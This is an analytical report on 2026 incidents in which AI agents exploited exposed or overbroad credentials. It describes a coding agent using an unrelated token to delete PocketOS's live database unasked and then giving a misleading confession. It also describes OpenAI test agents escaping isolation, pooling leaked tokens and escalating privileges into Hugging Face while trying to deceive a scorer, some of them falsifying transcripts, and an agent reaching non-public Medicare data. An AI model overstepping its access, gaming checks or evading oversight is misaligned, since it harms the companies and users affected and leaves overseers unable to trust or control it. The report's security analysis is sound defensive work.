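The clearest change is in speed. Midnight Blizzard made few password attempts and made them slowly, while the PaperCut attacker went from an empty folder to a first victim in an afternoon. Part of that gain comes from ordinary automation, since a conventional program can also attack many servers at the same time after someone has written it. The agents' distinctive contribution was helping to write, test and repair the program. GreyNoise's timeline includes a bug that the system found and fixed automatically mid-campaign.

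Attackers need less skill than they did, although the evidence is uneven. The attacker who targeted the 14 companies clearly relied on the agent for technical work he could not do. The PaperCut attacker had a large collection of hacking tools and had kept the list of countries to avoid from previous campaigns, which suggests experience. Anthropic (2026) reports that a hacktivist, several criminals and a state spy each ran campaigns that would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. Cisco's Talos security group studied AI records that hackers had left exposed online, and Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that hackers of all skill levels were using mostly closed commercial models. Such records probably overrepresent careless attackers, and more competent ones may be using agents in ways nobody has yet observed.

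None of these reports gives a reliable price for an attack. Attackers presumably save the most on labour. Some also avoid paying for the AI by using stolen Claude installations or, like the hacktivist in Anthropic's report, stolen keys. A company's forgotten AI keys are therefore valuable to thieves even if they don't give access to the company's own data.

The ways attackers get in have changed much less. Koch (2026) argues in *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* that agents reduce the time, skill and money needed for each step of an attack without having to invent new kinds of attack. Koch cites figures from the telecoms company Verizon in which abused credentials and software flaws were still the leading routes of entry in 2025. The DFIR Report's *Bissa Scanner Exposed* (2026) describes a campaign that fits this pattern. With help from Claude Code, the operators scanned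 millions of targets for one known flaw, broke in more than 900 times and collected secrets from the victims.

This evidence mostly supports the view that organisations face an old problem of poor security hygiene. A second login factor would probably have kept the attackers out of both Colonial and Microsoft, and an AI agent with the same password would have needed it too. The PaperCut campaign fits that view less well, because a school that installed security fixes once a month, a respectable routine until recently, could have had its server compromised within five days of the advisory.

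Forgotten accounts have no equivalent of that advisory. PaperCut could warn its customers about the flaw, but nobody outside Colonial was likely to warn it about an old VPN profile. An agent might well have shortened the attack on Microsoft, where the intruders had to notice that one disused application had far more access than it should, because agents can search many records with little human effort. But neither the PaperCut campaign nor the 14 breaches, as Help Net Security describes them, shows an attacker's agent getting in through a long-forgotten account.

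## A coding agent that deleted PocketOS's database with a token it found

On the afternoon of Friday 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. No attacker was involved. The agent was doing routine work for PocketOS when it ran into a login problem, and it responded by using a token from a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token but did not know that it could be used to delete anything.

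The two fullest accounts both come from parties to the dispute that followed. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, mainly blamed Railway, which hosted the database, and Cursor, which makes the coding tool, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Mahmoud Abdelwahab responded for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The accounts agree on most of the events but disagree about how Railway's tokens work and what happened to the backups.

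The deletion happened on 24 April. Crane wrote about it on Saturday the 25th, describing the previous afternoon, and he places it one day after an announcement that Railway made on 23 April. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* and the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page give the same date. Some accounts, including Lushbinary's *AI Agent Production Guardrails* (2026), give 25 April, probably because Crane wrote his account that day.

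### From a failed login to a deleted database

PocketOS used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as the model. The agent was working in the staging environment, a test copy of the system where mistakes are supposed to be harmless, when it found a credential that did not match. It decided to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, a unit of storage on Railway's servers, although nobody had asked it to delete anything.

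The agent needed a credential to delete the volume. It searched for one, found a Railway token in an unrelated file and sent Railway a single request. The volume turned out to hold the live data. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds, which seems to exclude the time the agent spent looking for the token.

Crane alerted Railway within ten minutes. Its chief executive, Jake Cooper, replied that this "1000% shouldn't be possible". The next morning, rental offices had no record of the drivers who arrived to collect their cars. PocketOS restored a backup that was three months old, and Crane spent the day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. The payment company Stripe was still billing the firms that had joined PocketOS in those three months, although the restored database had no accounts for them.

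### A token whose scope its owners did not know

PocketOS had created the token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses where its services appear. According to Crane, the screen where PocketOS created it carried no warning that the token could also delete live storage. He says the company would never have stored the token if it had known this.

The token was an exposed credential with a far wider scope than its purpose required. It was not orphaned, because PocketOS was still responsible for it, but Crane doesn't say whether the company still needed it. The wholesaler's bank password also gave more access than necessary, but the accountant had chosen the wider package on a form, while PocketOS did not realise it was choosing a scope.

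Crane says that every Railway token is effectively all-powerful. Abdelwahab disputes this, saying that some tokens are narrower. An account token gives access to everything its owner has on Railway, a workspace token to one team's area, and a project token to a single project, and a project token can be limited to one environment, such as staging. PocketOS's token was an account token. Abdelwahab concedes that the process did not make the choice of token obvious and that the easiest path gave more access than the work required.

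Abdelwahab is right that narrower tokens existed, but using one might not have saved the database. All three kinds limit where a token works, and Abdelwahab does not describe any that limits what it can do there. Abdelwahab also lists a login system with finer permissions, but Railway designed it for other companies' apps. If PocketOS was managing the domains of its live service, it needed a token for the live environment, and that token might also have been able to delete the live volume. A token for staging alone would have blocked the deletion, but it could not have managed live domains.

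### The old deletion route and the backups

The case involved two leftovers, PocketOS's token and what Abdelwahab calls a "legacy endpoint" in Railway's API, the interface that other programs use. The agent sent its request to that endpoint, and the deletion took effect at once. When a customer deleted a volume through Railway's website instead, the company waited 48 hours before erasing it, and the customer could change their mind during that time.

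In *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, a thread on Railway's forum, a customer, sungkhum, asked about the incident. A reply on the company's behalf confirmed that the website's delay had been in place for some time. So Railway had decided that instant deletion was too dangerous for people clicking buttons but had left it in place for programs. Colonial's rule for remote access had a similar gap. Railway had some reason for keeping the old behaviour, because customers' automated scripts relied on the API carrying out requests immediately.

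Crane and Abdelwahab give different accounts of what happened to the backups. Crane says that Railway kept a volume's backups inside the volume, and he quotes its documentation as saying that "wiping a volume deletes all backups". Abdelwahab says the old route also deleted the backups' entries, which made the backups look unavailable. He adds that Railway keeps separate "disaster backups" at another site, whether or not the customer has set up their own.

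Tom's Hardware reported within the week that Railway had restored the database, apparently in full, after early signs that it could not. The data most likely came from the disaster backups, though Abdelwahab does not say so outright. Many summaries of the case, including heise online's *AI agent deletes data*, stop at Crane's first account and so suggest that three months of records were lost for good. The lasting harm seems to have been several days of disruption and a lot of manual work. But more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether recovery was possible, so PocketOS could not plan around backups it didn't know existed.

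Railway then changed the API so that deletions through it also wait 48 hours, and delayed the deletion of backups too. It promised to review how customers choose a token's scope.

### Which change would have prevented the loss

Crane calls the event a failure of Cursor, of Railway and of backup design. Other people blamed PocketOS. One forum user wrote that customers would be fine as long as they did not keep a key for their live system in a random file. Ram Varadarajan, who runs the security company Acalvio, asked in Hackread's report why anyone gave an agent such credentials without a circuit breaker. PocketOS never actually gave the agent the token, but it did let the agent work where the token was stored. Madden (2026), writing for the database tool company Prisma in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, argues that losses of this kind are failures of tools, not agents.

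These claims are easier to judge if we change one thing at a time and ask whether PocketOS would still have lost its data.

If the model had stopped at the mismatch and asked a person, the database would not have been deleted. The model's choice was therefore a cause of the loss, and Anthropic has good reason to train it differently. But PocketOS could not ensure that the model would stop and ask. The company was already paying for Anthropic's flagship model and had written safety rules into its project.

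Cursor could have held the request until a person approved it. Crane quotes Cursor's documentation, which describes guardrails that can stop commands that might destroy a live system. He does not say whether PocketOS had them switched on or whether the agent needed approval to run commands, so it is unclear whether the guardrails failed or were never active. He does point to an earlier failure in December 2025, when a member of Cursor's team acknowledged a critical bug in a mode meant to keep the agent from changing anything. Even with an approval step, a developer who believed the agent was working in staging might have approved the deletion of what looked like a staging volume.

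PocketOS could have prevented the deletion by keeping the token where the agent could not read it, unless the agent had found another credential. The company is partly to blame for this, but a developer who thinks a token can only edit web addresses will not guard it as carefully as one that gives access to the database. A recent copy of the data with a different provider would not have stopped the agent, but it would have reduced the gap in the data from three months to perhaps a day. Failing to keep that copy was the more serious omission, because PocketOS could have made one without knowing anything about the token.

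Railway could have applied its 48-hour delay to deletions made through the API. The agent would still have sent its request, and PocketOS might have been offline for a while, but Crane noticed within minutes and could have undone the deletion. This is the strongest single change because it works whether the request comes from an agent, a faulty script or a tired engineer. Like the ceiling on total positions that Knight lacked, it also doesn't depend on anyone knowing which leftover code or credential will cause trouble, and Railway had already built it. Requiring the volume's name to be typed as confirmation would have been weaker, since an agent can do that as easily as a person can. Crane therefore asks for confirmations that an agent cannot complete by itself.

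Railway also offers AI tools a newer connection with short-lived tokens and a fixed set of actions. Abdelwahab writes that an agent using it cannot "go rogue". It would not have helped here, because the agent had a command line and a working token, so it could use the old connection instead.

### The agent's written confession

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the database. The agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked, and had violated every principle it was given. Crane presents this reply as the agent "on the record", and much of the coverage featured it.

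The agent's explanation is weak evidence of why it acted. A language model that explains an earlier action can reread the conversation and describe what it did, but it has no dependable access to what produced the choice. It writes a plausible explanation, and an angry question makes an apologetic one more likely. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for a later model, Claude Opus 5, notes that the model often says it cannot introspect reliably, though those statements are also self-reports and deserve the same caution.

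The agent also overstated its violation in the confession. The rule it quoted against itself forbids destructive commands in git, the system programmers use to track versions of their code, and deleting a storage volume is not a git command. The agent defied the rule's purpose but not its wording. The log of what the agent ran, and any reasoning it wrote before the deletion, would be better evidence than anything it wrote afterwards.

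### What Anthropic's own tests had found

Anthropic had seen Opus 4.6 take other people's credentials before the PocketOS incident. *Claude Opus 4.6 is Smarter — and Harder to Monitor*, a video by Claudius Papirus about the model's system card (the document on testing that a developer publishes with a model), describes two cases from use inside Anthropic in which the model used a token without asking anyone. In one, the model had to submit a code change on GitHub but was not logged in, so it searched the system, found another person's misplaced access token and used that. In the other, it had no tool for consulting an internal knowledge base, so it took a Slack token from the machine and used it to message a bot.

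This closely resembles the PocketOS incident. In both cases, the agent lacked a login, went searching, and found a token that somebody had left accessible. Anthropic calls its reports from internal use anecdotal, so they show that the behaviour occurs but not how often.

In Anthropic's formal tests, which covered more than a hundred realistic coding scenarios, Opus 4.6 was more cautious than its predecessor, Opus 4.5, about risky actions, including wiping data volumes. But most of Anthropic's examples show the model warning users about their own dangerous instructions, whereas at PocketOS the agent initiated the deletion itself.

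In another test, Anthropic gave models tasks on a simulated computer and made the intended solution impossible. Some versions of the tasks included an obviously unwanted shortcut, such as taking credentials to get past a login. Opus 4.6 was slightly less likely than Opus 4.5 to take the worst shortcuts, but it found other unauthorised workarounds more often than earlier models did, even when its instructions discouraged them. This suggests that buying the best model and writing rules for it did not make PocketOS safe.

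An outside test gave a higher figure for a related behaviour. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 4.6 Found a Gym API Flaw* reports that the model exploited an access flaw in nine of ten runs. The security company Aikido ran the test with one agent and one invented application, and with the model's extended reasoning switched off, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary work.

The only rate from real use comes from the Opus 5 card of July 2026. Anthropic's internal monitoring detected the model trying to get around safety filters or network restrictions and, more rarely, trying to reach a service illegitimately. These attempts made up fewer than 0.01% of the model's monitored responses, but an agent may produce hundreds of responses in one task. If each task took 200 responses and every incident fell in a different task, at most one task in 50 would be affected. The true figure may be far lower,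 and only some of the incidents would involve attempts to use a found credential.

### Passwords in a machine's stored settings

An agent can cause harm by leaking a credential, even if it never uses it to log in. Udinmwen (2026) reported in TechRadar on 22 November, in *'I leaked secrets': An AI agent confessed to its own data leak*, that a coding assistant could not find its configuration file during a routine code review. It instead read all the settings stored on the machine and leaked working passwords. The exposed credentials included passwords for live systems and tokens for personnel systems. The assistant had repeatedly read whole configuration files over ten sessions.

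TechRadar tagged the article with the names of NordLayer, a network security company, and its product AI Scout, so the account probably originates with NordLayer. A security vendor has a commercial interest in such stories. The assistant's "confession" is no better evidence than the one at PocketOS, and a log of the files the assistant opened would be stronger evidence.

The mechanism is still plausible. Programs often keep passwords in a machine's settings so that they can start without a person typing them in, and an assistant that reads every setting to find one will read the passwords too. What it reads normally goes to the company that runs the model and may remain in the session's records. Narrower scopes would have limited what a thief could do with those passwords but would not have stopped the leak. Preventing it required keeping the passwords where the assistant could not read them.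 Once the assistant had read them, the owner needed to rotate them.

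## OpenAI's test agents and the exposed credentials at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face. Unlike the agent at PocketOS, which had used a single token, OpenAI's agents found credentials belonging to users of several services, shared them with each other and used some of them to obtain more powerful credentials inside Hugging Face.

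Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI acknowledged its part five days later. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), published on 27 July, reconstructs the attack from the victim's side. OpenAI released a 37-page technical report on 26 August. The research groups METR and Redwood Research released a 91-page analysis the same day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

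Six leftovers gave the agents much of their access. OpenAI describes the two on its own systems and the leaked user tokens. *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants*, trackr.live's analysis of the intrusion, describes the two inside Hugging Face.

| Leftover | Who could have known of it | What it opened | Its condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credential for OpenAI's package service | OpenAI, which gave it to many research workloads | Software packages, and a place where agents could leave each other messages | Shared, and in regular use |
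| Old credential-renewal function in the same service, misused on 26 June | JFrog, which makes the software, and OpenAI, which ran it, though the flaw was new to both | Administrator rights over the package service | Made an ordinary credential far too broad |
| Hugging Face user tokens, one used on 13 May and six found on 26 May | The users they belonged to | Those users' accounts, where agents set up a relay to other websites | Exposed |
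| 14 Hugging Face user tokens, found on 10 July | The users, whoever published the dataset, and Hugging Face as its host | The right to publish from those users' accounts | Exposed |
| Stored secret holding 136 keys | Hugging Face | Its private network, and the connector credential below | Too much in one place |
| Connector credential | Hugging Face | Full control of at least two groups of servers, by Hugging Face's account | Shared and too broad |

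These credentials were a problem because too many people or programs could use them, or because they gave access to too much. No published evidence shows that any of them was stale in the way the wholesaler's old password was. OpenAI's shared credential was in daily use, and neither company says whether the owners of the leaked tokens still needed them.

### One credential for many workloads

OpenAI's test agents sometimes need to install software, so OpenAI let them download it from an internal package service, JFrog's Artifactory. Many research workloads used the same credential for this. A shared credential makes it harder to tell from the logs which agent did what, and its owner can't revoke it for one user without cutting off the rest.

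On 12 May an agent in a training run needed a data file it could not reach. It left a note in the package service asking other agents to upload the file if they had it. Agents in other runs found such notes and added their own, and came to use the service as a message board. They used the credential OpenAI had given them and did not exploit any flaw.

The old renewal function had a flaw that agents used on 26 June to turn the shared credential into one with administrator rights. They then created administrator accounts for themselves. Railway's old deletion route was a comparable leftover, although Railway knew how it behaved. OpenAI blocked the renewal function in early July and resumed its tests on 7 July, so the tests evidently did not depend on it. Blocking the function earlier would have prevented the June takeover.

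OpenAI also removed the shared credential from new workloads, but on 8 July the agents built a new message board without using a credential. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the package service accepted the necessary requests without a login, a form of ambient authority that rotating credentials does not remove.

### The leaked user tokens

The agents were already using other people's credentials in May. On 13 May, an agent searching for the same missing file tried a Hugging Face token that its owner had exposed online. On 26 May, agents found six more tokens and used them to create a repository on Hugging Face and a relay that let them reach other websites. OpenAI has found no evidence connecting this activity to the July break-in.

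The 14 tokens of 10 July were in a public dataset on Hugging Face itself. An agent confirmed that all of them could be used to make changes on the platform, then posted them on the message board so that agents in later tests could use them. In its August post, OpenAI says the agent "reconstructed" the tokens, so they may have been incomplete or altered in the dataset. That could explain why nobody had noticed them, but OpenAI does not elaborate.

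The owners could have rotated their tokens if they had known about the leak. Hugging Face was better placed to find out, because it hosted the dataset and had issued the tokens. A regular search of public datasets for working tokens might have found the leaked ones, depending on how the dataset stored them.

These tokens were supposed to give access only to their owners' accounts. But Hugging Face's servers automatically process the datasets that users publish, and those servers held credentials for the company's live systems. On 11 July the agents published a dataset that exploited a previously unknown flaw to get a server's credentials. This is a confused deputy attack, in which a program is tricked into misusing access that the attacker lacks.

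The agents may not have needed the leaked tokens. Hugging Face accounts are free, and an agent that managed to register one could have published the same dataset. Cancelling the 14 tokens would have slowed the agents but not repaired the server.

In addition to those of Hugging Face users, the agents used a leaked credential belonging to a customer of a storage provider that OpenAI calls Organization 1. They found it on 9 July in an archive of a public text-sharing site and used the account to store stolen credentials and attack tools. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits its autonomous AI models also compromised credentials on other platforms* reports that OpenAI counted four affected accounts on four services, two of them with read-only access.

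### The 136 keys and the connector

Hugging Face runs its services on clusters, groups of servers managed as one system. Once the agents could run their own code on a server, they obtained tokens for a storage program's service accounts. trackr.live reports that these accounts could start new programs anywhere in the cluster, which let the agents take over a server completely. The tokens were valid for 24 hours. According to OpenAI, the agents went from running code on one server to having administrator or similar access across several clusters in under 13 hours, so the time limit was too long to help.

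The agents could then read the cluster's stored secrets, including the one with 136 keys. Hugging Face had reason to store these keys where its programs could fetch them, but keeping so many in one secret meant that an intruder who read it gained access to several unrelated systems.

One key was for Hugging Face's VPN and was labeled for automated software-building jobs. The agents used it to connect an outside machine they controlled to the company's private network, which let them bypass the network protections on its source code. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that they could reach 181 devices this way.

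The same stored secret contained the credential for the connector, a program that links the clusters. The clusters shared this credential, and Hugging Face had mistakenly put the connector's account in the group with full administrator rights. According to Hugging Face's timeline, as trackr.live reports it, the agents gained full control of two clusters within one second. OpenAI says only that they gained administrator-equivalent access to one cluster and created a highly privileged program in another.

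noze dates the mistake to years earlier but does not say how it knows. If that is right, the connector is the closest of the six to the forgotten permission in the Nx attack. A list of every account with full administrator rights, with a reason next to each, would probably have revealed the mistake whatever its age. Giving each cluster its own connector credential would have limited the damage even if nobody had spotted it.

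### What the agents took and what stopped them

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions that the agents took between 9 and 13 July, according to a summary reprinted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). It recovered them from logs on an outside machine that the agents had used as a base, so the full number may be higher. According to noze's daily figures, the agents took 44% of the actions on Saturday 11 July, the day after they found the 14 tokens.

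Hugging Face told Fortune (2026) that most of the actions failed. Access limits stopped some of them. One agent obtained a server's temporary credentials and could read information about that server, but Hugging Face's systems refused its requests for stored secrets and for a wider view of the cluster. At OpenAI, agents' early attempts on 9 July to regain administrator rights over the rebuilt package service also failed. But a refusal does little to set an agent back, and other agents did reach Hugging Face's secrets.

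The agents took one precaution that the agent at PocketOS had not taken. Adrien Carreira, an engineer who co-wrote Hugging Face's timeline, told Fortune that whenever an agent sent the cloud provider a destructive request, it asked only for a simulation.

Hugging Face says the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets. Their names and files suggest they held challenges and solutions for ExploitGym, the hacking test the agents were taking, and for a related test, CyberGym. The agents also read operational records of searches on the dataset server. OpenAI adds that the agents downloaded four private repositories of Hugging Face's own code and collected credentials for its databases, cloud accounts and staff messaging.

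Hugging Face found no tampering with its software packages or with the public models, datasets and applications it hosts. The agents had write access to the company's source code and proposed one change to set off an automated job, but nobody merged it. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* rightly warns against reading too much into such findings. Logs that show no bulk copying don't prove that no data was taken, and the agents had encrypted much of what they sent out.

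### Credentials the agents left behind

On 13 July the agents stole the key that OpenAI's package service used to sign its tokens, which let them create administrator credentials whenever they wanted. They left a copy of the key in a part of the service that anyone with a connection could read.

Six days later, in a separate test, agents running a different internal model found the copy and used it to create a new administrator credential for themselves. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also describes this reuse. The same day, agents read 956 secrets from the service where OpenAI stores its credentials. OpenAI treats these events as separate from the attack on Hugging Face.

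The copied key fits the definition of an orphaned credential unusually well, because the agents that stole it had no continuing responsibility for it and OpenAI did not know the copy existed. Rotating the signing key would have made the copy useless, but organisations normally rotate keys on a schedule or after learning of a theft, and this key was reused less than a week after it was stolen.

### Why the earlier warnings did not end the activity

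OpenAI staff had seen parts of this behaviour weeks before the break-in. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool detected a scan of the research network. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym run and saw that its agents were using the package service to exchange messages and move through the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop.

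That decision is easier to understand given that agents in a hacking test are expected to probe computers, so a scan from one would look less alarming than a scan from the payroll department. But the agents had gained administrator rights the day before, and they kept those rights for another week.

On 4 July the agents' activity overloaded the package service and it stopped working. Responders investigated the next day, found the unauthorised accounts, took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. The rebuilt service came online on 6 July, and by the early hours of 8 July agents had reached the internet again by another route.

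OpenAI says that the leaders who handled the July response did not know about the message board or understand what the communication between agents meant. The June responders and the team that had seen the board in May did know about it. Unlike the staff at Knight Capital, OpenAI's staff investigated their alerts and fixed real faults, but they treated the problem as a compromised package service, and the agents that had compromised it went back to work.

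noze reports that several of Hugging Face's security systems also produced warnings during the attack, but nobody prioritized them highly enough or connected them in time. Much of the attack took place over a weekend.

### How the companies found the link and what they changed

Credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced helped to identify the attacker. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in the Organization 1 account, and called to have them replaced. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of its own incident. The companies realised only then that they might be investigating the same event.

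Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company revoked and rotated the affected credentials, began a wider precautionary rotation and tightened its rules on which programs may start in its clusters. Serious alerts now reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week. The company also advised users to rotate their tokens. noze adds that Hugging Face has stopped ordinary programs in the clusters from reaching the cloud service that had given the agents server credentials.

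To rotate stolen credentials, a company has to know which ones were stolen. According to noze, a simple search of Hugging Face's logs found only a quarter of the secrets the company eventually recovered, because the agents had disguised the rest. Commercial AI models refused to help decode the material, much as Claude had blocked the researchers at OALABS. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, on its own servers. This also avoided sending the stolen credentials to an outside provider.

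OpenAI deleted 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and removed the package service from the test environment. Its longer-term plan focuses on stronger isolation, monitoring of agents' written reasoning and changes to training. The plan includes much less detail on how OpenAI will issue credentials, limit their scope and retire them, although the shared credential was one of the first things the agents misused.

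OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI improved the monitoring with the incident in mind, so the more informative test will be whether it detects behaviour nobody has seen before.

### Why the agents did it

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the fullest account of the agents' motives. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt worked at OpenAI for six days on behalf of METR and Redwood Research, and had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. They estimate that roughly 1,200 agents used the July message board and about 700 of these took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

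In ExploitGym, an agent must break into a program through a particular weakness and retrieve a piece of text, called a flag, as proof. Some tasks are impossible because the weakness can't be exploited. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. The agents had large budgets for reasoning and rarely gave up.

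The agents worked out how to calculate the flags within hours of starting the board. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected the automated scorer to check whether they had obtained the flag in the intended way. Hundreds of them looked for ways to deceive the scorer, which led to the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the agents could have passed with the flags they already had, and the break-in did not improve their scores.

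Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, whereas Hugging Face had inferred a simpler motive, stealing the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues' conclusion seems better supported because they could read the agents' reasoning, while Hugging Face had to infer the motive from commands and stolen files. The agents also wrote this reasoning as they worked, whereas PocketOS's agent wrote its apology afterward.

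Some agents recognised that they were going too far. According to OpenAI's August post, one agent noted that the group's attack on an outside company with a leaked token was "arguably unauthorized", but then returned to its goal. Another hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems until a fellow agent posted an instruction to go ahead, with a six-minute deadline. OpenAI concluded that the agents did not consistently distrust goals from each other. It also found that probing of off-limits infrastructure had increased during one of the main model's training runs because the probing was sometimes rewarded.

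OpenAI set the investigation's scope and could remove non-public information, although the investigators say they lost nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. They did not examine the events of May or the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, and they left much of the reading to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. They found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts, on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed altered the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two statements may concern different records, but neither document reconciles them.

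### Whether the moves were new

The SANS Internet Storm Center said the techniques were mundane and only the autonomy was new. noze similarly blames ordinary mistakes with credentials for turning a compromise into a serious incident. In *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, Horatau (2026) describes the incident as a failure of security operations. OpenAI isolated its agents from each other but gave them all access to one component with a network connection, whereas web browser designers have long assumed that any sandbox will eventually fail.

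Hugging Face largely shares this view, concluding that "machine-speed offense makes ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders" (quoted in Willison, 2026). An attacker who can test thousands of paths in a weekend is likely to find the one connector with too many permissions, which a slower attacker might miss.

OpenAI, by contrast, calls the incident the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation. It also argues that agents can combine credentials and permissions into routes that people would miss if they assessed each weakness separately. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises OpenAI from the opposite direction to Horatau, for treating the problem as mostly prosaic.

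The familiar view is largely right about the credentials. A competent human intruder could have used each of the six leftovers, and ordinary limits on the connector and the stored keys would have contained much of the damage. The incident therefore doesn't show that an organisation can be compromised despite applying the ordinary controls properly.

There were other differences besides speed and persistence. Agents in supposedly separate tests pooled what they found, so a token discovered by one was soon available to hundreds. Nobody intended an attack, and Hugging Face had little reason to expect one from a customer's software test. The events at OpenAI also count against relying on security hygiene alone. Its staff sensibly removed the shared credential and blocked the faulty function, but the agents found another unknown flaw within two days.

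SANS published its assessment before the August reports, and part of it is now out of date. SANS advised readers to treat OpenAI's story as possible marketing until somebody corroborated it. Hugging Face's forensic work and the METR and Redwood study have since largely corroborated it. SANS also cited results in which the strongest models solved only about 10–20% of such hacking tasks. By August, OpenAI's models had together solved 700 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks at least once. That is an easier standard than a single model's success rate, but it weakens the argument that agents are still bad at this work.

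### How far the reduced safeguards limit the case

The agents ran without OpenAI's usual filters against dangerous hacking requests, and the model behind most of the attack was an internal prototype, trained to be persistent and never intended for release. Neither condition will apply to an office that installs a coding agent.

OpenAI tested how much the missing safeguards mattered. With the instructions and software that surround its released products, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym fell, in the largest case by a factor of more than 100. A second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in each run that OpenAI checked. OpenAI describes these results as preliminary, and it has an interest in showing that its products are safe. Even so, they are a good reason not to use the number of attacking agents to predict what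 would happen in ordinary use.

A hundredfold reduction would still leave about seven of the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face. Those seven might never have found each other or divided up the work, but a single agent found the 14 tokens.

GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells to customers, took part with its safeguards reduced. One of its agents checked that leaked Hugging Face tokens worked and used them to create a repository. Another repeated an attack that let it run code on a Hugging Face server. The prototype went first, but a commercial model could already use what it had found.

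The agent that tried a stranger's Hugging Face token on 13 May was looking for a protein data file during a training run. Nobody had asked it to break into anything, so the hacking test cannot explain the events of May. OpenAI's research runs often lack its production safeguards too, so the same caution applies.

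## Australia's Medicare statistics portal and other neglected websites

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching a question about medical spending got into non-public files on a website where the Australian government publishes statistics. Like the agent that tried a stranger's Hugging Face token in May, it was not taking a hacking test. It did not use a stolen or leaked password, because the site had let people in without one for more than a decade. Security experts have questioned whether the agent hacked the site at all.

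The website was Services Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. Services Australia is the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The portal lets anyone generate reports on the use of Medicare services and spending on medicines.

### The 97 days between access and announcement

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government body that compiles health statistics. Around 4 or 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian time, it turned to the Medicare portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. Some accounts give the date as 18 June, the date in the United States at the time. Xinhua's *OpenAI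 apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reports that the agent ran on an internal model that was still in training, without the safeguards of OpenAI's public products.

Neither OpenAI nor Services Australia noticed the incident at the time. OpenAI found it while reviewing its agents' earlier activity after the Hugging Face break-in, and its security team had documented it by 12 August. OpenAI did not email Services Australia until 10 September. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which draws on reports in the Guardian and TechCrunch, says OpenAI's explanation was that it had wanted to finish investigating before giving the agencies a detailed account. OpenAI now says it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. According to Bot Mutiny, the model reached four Australian government systems in June.

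The email arrived at 2.42 a.m. on a Thursday, at an address where the public can report security flaws. Staff checked that inbox once a day and first saw the message at 2.12 p.m. on Friday. They began testing the claim on Monday and confirmed a vulnerability on Tuesday 15 September. The agency told the Australian Signals Directorate the same day. The prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email, and Services Australia first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September.

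Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach in New York on 23 September (24 September in Australia). Coker (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that Albanese criticised both the delay and OpenAI's use of a general mailbox. The mailbox was an odd choice because such inboxes are meant for outsiders who have found a flaw, and OpenAI was reporting what its own software had done. But the mailbox accounts for only a day and a half of the 97 days between access and announcement. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the incident and another 29 to send the email.

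OpenAI apologised on 28 September. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, flew to Sydney and told a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had introduced new measures to prevent a repeat (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*).

### Three accounts of how the agent got in

Much of what outsiders know about the portal's history comes from old copies of its pages saved by the Internet Archive, which Alexander Martin (2026) examined for The Record in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*. The portal had required no login for over a decade. An upgrade in March 2025 added a login page but also switched on guest access, which signs in any visitor automatically without a password. The portal's code then sent people who wanted Medicare statistics to the guest route.

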